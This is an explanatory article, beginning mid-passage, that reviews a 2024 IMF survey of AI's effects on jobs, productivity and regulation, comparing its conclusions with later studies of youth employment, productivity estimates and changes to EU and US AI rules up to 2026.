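Manera had worked with the task framework and on the taxation of automation, both of which matter for the review's discussion of jobs. Comunale had surveyed a policy literature before and had spent years comparing countries, which is useful for a paper that covers regulation in the EU, the United States, China and elsewhere.

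The two also relied on Hites Ahir's daily newsletter of AI news, which they call "a key input" to the review. Academic journals would have been too slow, since generative AI had come to wide attention only in late 2022 and governments were still drafting their rules. Comunale and Manera included information up to 13 March 2024, and the IMF published the review on 22 March.

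## What did the 2024 review of AI find, and how has it held up?

Comunale and Manera concluded in March 2024 that AI could affect most occupations, but that the evidence did not yet show whether it would destroy jobs or how much it would raise productivity. They also found that economists and regulators were mostly working on different questions, and that countries' rules differed widely. The first conclusion still holds for employment as a whole, though newer American data show a growing shortfall in jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Their description of the rules is now partly out of date, because the United States has revoked the order they covered and the EU has postponed some of the main duties in its AI law.

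Comunale and Manera distinguish machine learning from generative AI. They use "machine learning" to mean systems that predict, classify or recognise patterns, such as software that spots fraudulent payments. Economists had about a decade of data on firms that used or developed such systems. Generative AI, which produces text and images, was so new in March 2024 that most of the evidence on it came from experiments with particular tasks.

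### Why task exposure does not mean job loss

Task exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could carry out. If AI could do four of a paralegal's ten tasks, the paralegal's exposure is 40 percent. The law firm might employ fewer paralegals, take on more cases, or decide that the software costs too much.

The best-known estimate is by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. According to the review, they found that up to 80 percent of American workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks "replaced" by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that 19 percent could have at least half replaced. The word "replaced" is a slip, because Eloundou and colleagues wrote that the tasks could be "affected". They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, so a worker may still do an exposed task, but faster.

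Other studies in the review try to separate automation from assistance. Researchers at the International Labour Organization estimated that AI could automate 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries and assist workers in another 13.4 percent. In low-income countries, the figures were 0.4 and 10.4 percent.

Cost also limits automation. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, which lets a machine check products or read scans. Among American jobs with tasks that computer vision could do, only 23 percent had at least one task worth automating at the prices of the time. Those tasks accounted for about 0.4 percent of wages outside farming.

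There was little direct evidence of how AI affected employment. In 100 case studies from eight rich countries, only 23 percent of firms said that AI had reduced the number of jobs for the workers concerned, and those firms moved the workers to other tasks. In experiments, generative AI helped inexperienced call-centre staff far more than experienced ones, apparently because it passed on what the best workers knew. It also narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. Comunale and Manera thought this might reduce wage inequality, but they did not predict that it would on the basis of a few experiments.

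### What has happened to jobs since

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to others since generative AI came into wide use. The estimate allows for firm-wide shocks, such as a fall in sales.

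In their August 2026 revision, with data through June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap had kept widening. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less-exposed workers. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less change in Denmark. In their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they linked surveys of 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to official employment records. They used difference-in-differences, a method that here compares the change in outcomes for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with the change for those that did not.

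The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), still shows no effect on earnings or hours. It rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and a revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* extends the result to early-career jobs. Employers did add tasks such as checking AI output, and some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to affect average earnings.

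The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish estimates stop around the end of 2024, and the American gap has grown since then. The methods also have different weaknesses. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters, so they could miss a change that affects both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so they could mistake anything else that hurt young programmers more than young nurses for an effect of AI.

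Interest rates are one possible explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring, because they rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that higher rates reduce employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI.

Another American study has similar results. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with data to the first half of 2026, compares occupations by how much their exposure rose as AI improved. Over three years, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9 percent in the quarter of occupations where exposure rose most, and grew by about 3 percent in the quarter where it rose least. In the first group, the number of young workers without a bachelor's degree fell by about 15 percent. This fits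 poorly with the common view that AI mainly threatens graduates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the early evidence mixed. It cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. It also cites a study of freelance work in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent.

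There is now fairly good evidence that job prospects have worsened for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence on how much of this AI caused. The call-centre experiment may have been misleading about their prospects. If AI lets a beginner work like someone with more experience, each beginner becomes more useful, but a firm may also need fewer of them. The experiment couldn't show this effect on hiring because it studied people who already had jobs.

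### How much more do firms produce?

Comunale and Manera report gains in sales per worker of 0 to 6.8 percent for firms that adopt AI. The range comes from three studies of technology older than ChatGPT. One study of American firms that invested in AI found no gain, one of German firms found 4.4 percent, and one of American firms that had patented AI inventions found 6.8 percent. The highest figure therefore describes companies that develop AI and may be a poor guide to the gains of a retailer that buys it.

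In a July 2024 policy brief for SUERF, a European network of central bankers, financiers and academics, Comunale and Manera updated their review of the research to mid-May. Estimates of AI's gain for the whole economy ranged from Daron Acemoglu's 0.7 percent to as much as 15 percent over ten years, from private-sector analysts. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 15 percent is for GDP, while Acemoglu's 0.7 percent is for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

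The brief lists what economists need for a better estimate: how many tasks firms can profitably automate, how much money this saves, how much AI helps workers with their remaining tasks, and how labour and capital adjust. Acemoglu's calculation shows why the answers vary so much. He assumed that AI can do 19.9 percent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by wages, that using it is profitable for 23 percent of those, and that it then cuts total costs by about 15 percent:

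0.199 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the result. The 23 percent figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, a different technology from chatbots.

Misch, Park and colleagues, also IMF economists, applied this method to 31 European countries in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (2025). They cite the 2024 review as a survey of firm-level studies. In their preferred scenario, AI raises productivity by about 1.1 percent over five years. Luxembourg gains about 2 percent, more than four times as much as Romania, because it has a large financial sector and its high wages give firms more reason to automate. Across all 44 scenarios, the estimates for Norway range from near zero to 5.1 percent.

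These estimates may be too low because the method leaves out new industries and faster scientific research, and holds AI's abilities constant. Misch and colleagues note that if AI became much cheaper to deploy, firms might profitably use it for about 80 percent of exposed tasks, which would raise the gains about three and a half times.

Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the cost of running some leading models has indeed fallen, by more than 99 percent. But they add that regulation, trust and the way firms organise work now limit adoption more than price does. *Artificial intelligence*, a New Zealand government review by Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), found no clear AI-driven rise in national productivity statistics as of early 2026. Comunale and Manera's caution about the size of the gains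 still looks right.

### Why governments regulate AI

Comunale and Manera give six reasons for regulating AI: competition, privacy, copyright, national security, ethics and bias, and financial stability. On competition, they worry most about chips, since Nvidia held an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design. Privacy is at risk because a model can leak personal data it was trained on or infer facts a person never disclosed. Copyright law was unsettled, since an American judge had ruled that a valid copyright requires a human author, while a Beijing court had protected images made with AI.

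The national security concerns cover cyberattacks and weapons, where countries may rush to be first. The main example of bias is an American health-care algorithm that used expected costs as a measure of medical need, so Black patients received less care than white patients. Of the reasons to regulate AI, regulators had covered financial stability least. If many banks rely on similar algorithms, they may all sell at once and turn a fall in prices into a crash.

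The table summarises the three main sets of rules as they stood in March 2024.

| | Approach | Examples of what it required |
|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Sort systems by risk before they reach the market | A ban on some uses; testing, records and human supervision for high-risk uses such as recruitment; fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
| United States: executive order of October 2023 | Leave the details to federal agencies, mostly through guidelines | Developers of the most powerful models had to give the government their safety-test results |
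| China: interim measures of August 2023 | Regulate public generative AI services and their content | Security assessments for services that could sway public opinion; providers liable for unlawful content |

### Are research and policy disconnected?

Comunale and Manera's second conclusion is that economists had mostly studied jobs and productivity, while binding rules mostly dealt with ethics, privacy and safety. In the abstract, they describe regulators' main topics as "not explored by the academic literature", which is too strong, because they cite computer scientists, lawyers and medical researchers on bias and privacy. Their conclusions make it clearer that the gap is between regulation and economics.

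There was some theory even in economics. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, for example, modelled developers who choose how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty brings more benefit but makes harm harder to predict, and developers bear only part of that harm, so they take too much risk. In the model, the best policy is to require a trial on a small group and make developers liable for some of the damage after full release. Simply approving algorithms that pass the trial is not enough, because developers would still put overly risky ones into trials.

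Economists lacked evidence on how rules affect firms and productivity. Misch and colleagues provided some. They estimated that the EU AI Act and national licensing rules for occupations could each reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by around 15 percent, and data privacy laws by 10 percent. Together, the three could reduce the gains by over 30 percent.

But these figures assume that regulation halves what AI can do in the tasks, occupations and industries it covers. Misch and colleagues chose one half as a middle value between no effect and a complete block. They call the exercise illustrative and don't estimate the benefits of the rules. The paper shows which kinds of regulation could matter most, but it can't show that the AI Act has slowed growth.

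The disconnect has probably widened in one respect, because the American order that Comunale and Manera singled out for addressing the labour market directly is no longer in force. It had required the president's economic advisers to assess AI's effects on jobs and the Secretary of Labor to identify ways to support displaced workers.

### Rules that diverge and change

The third conclusion is that national rules differ because governments face hard trade-offs. Strict rules may protect people but drive investment abroad, and every country hopes to gain from being early. Comunale and Manera also warned that technology might advance faster than legislation.

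President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. The order had relied heavily on guidelines from federal agencies, which made it easy to write and to undo. The EU kept its law but delayed part of it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, so the first of these duties will start more than six years later.

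Both changes fit the review's argument about trade-offs, though the EU also delayed because the technical standards firms needed to comply were not ready. The EU and the United States have both moved towards lighter or later duties, but the gap between them remains because the EU still has a binding law and the United States no longer has the order that Comunale and Manera compared with it.

They recommended better data and closer cooperation between countries. They wanted records of which tasks workers and machines perform in each kind of business, citing as a precedent an 1899 study commissioned by the US Congress that compared hand and machine labour in this way. Two years after the review, Barhoumi and colleagues were still asking for better data on tasks and AI use, as well as international coordination on standards and taxes.

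The review closes by warning that some governments keep their rules deliberately loose, betting that the risks will stay small and local. If dangers cross borders instead, Comunale and Manera write, "there will be no time left for belated international cooperation." That claim is stronger than the rest of the paper supports. They do not estimate how likely such dangers are or how quickly they would spread, and countries have sometimes cooperated during a crisis. Preparing early is still reasonable, since agreements take years to negotiate.

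### How reliable is the survey, and who uses it?

The review is a narrative survey, which means Comunale and Manera chose and interpreted the studies themselves. The main text doesn't list the databases they searched, the terms they used or their reasons for excluding studies, as a systematic review would so that someone else could repeat the search. A narrative survey was sensible for a new field that mixed economics, law and news, but readers can't tell whether the range of 0 to 6.8 percent reflects all the good studies or only the ones Comunale and Manera knew.

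In their section on competition, Comunale and Manera judge the risk of monopoly in training AI models to be moderate, partly because open-source models offer an alternative. They do not discuss a 2023 paper by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, which treats the leading models as natural monopolies because they are very expensive to build and cheap to run. Le Quesne and colleagues rely heavily on that paper and conclude that the risks from market power are significant.

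Other researchers have used the review mostly as a guide to the literature. In June 2026, the economics index IDEAS listed 15 works citing it, on subjects from financial crises and competition policy to workers' exposure in poorer countries. The review had 1,395 downloads on the research site SSRN. Those are respectable numbers for a working paper, but policymakers do not always use it. Le Quesne and colleagues discuss many of the same topics for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation without citing the review. Barhoumi and colleagues do not cite it either, although one of them, Anh Dinh Minh Nguyen, wrote the 2023 paper on economic uncertainty with Comunale.

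Comunale's later publications on the subject include the SUERF brief and the 2025 journal version of the robot model.
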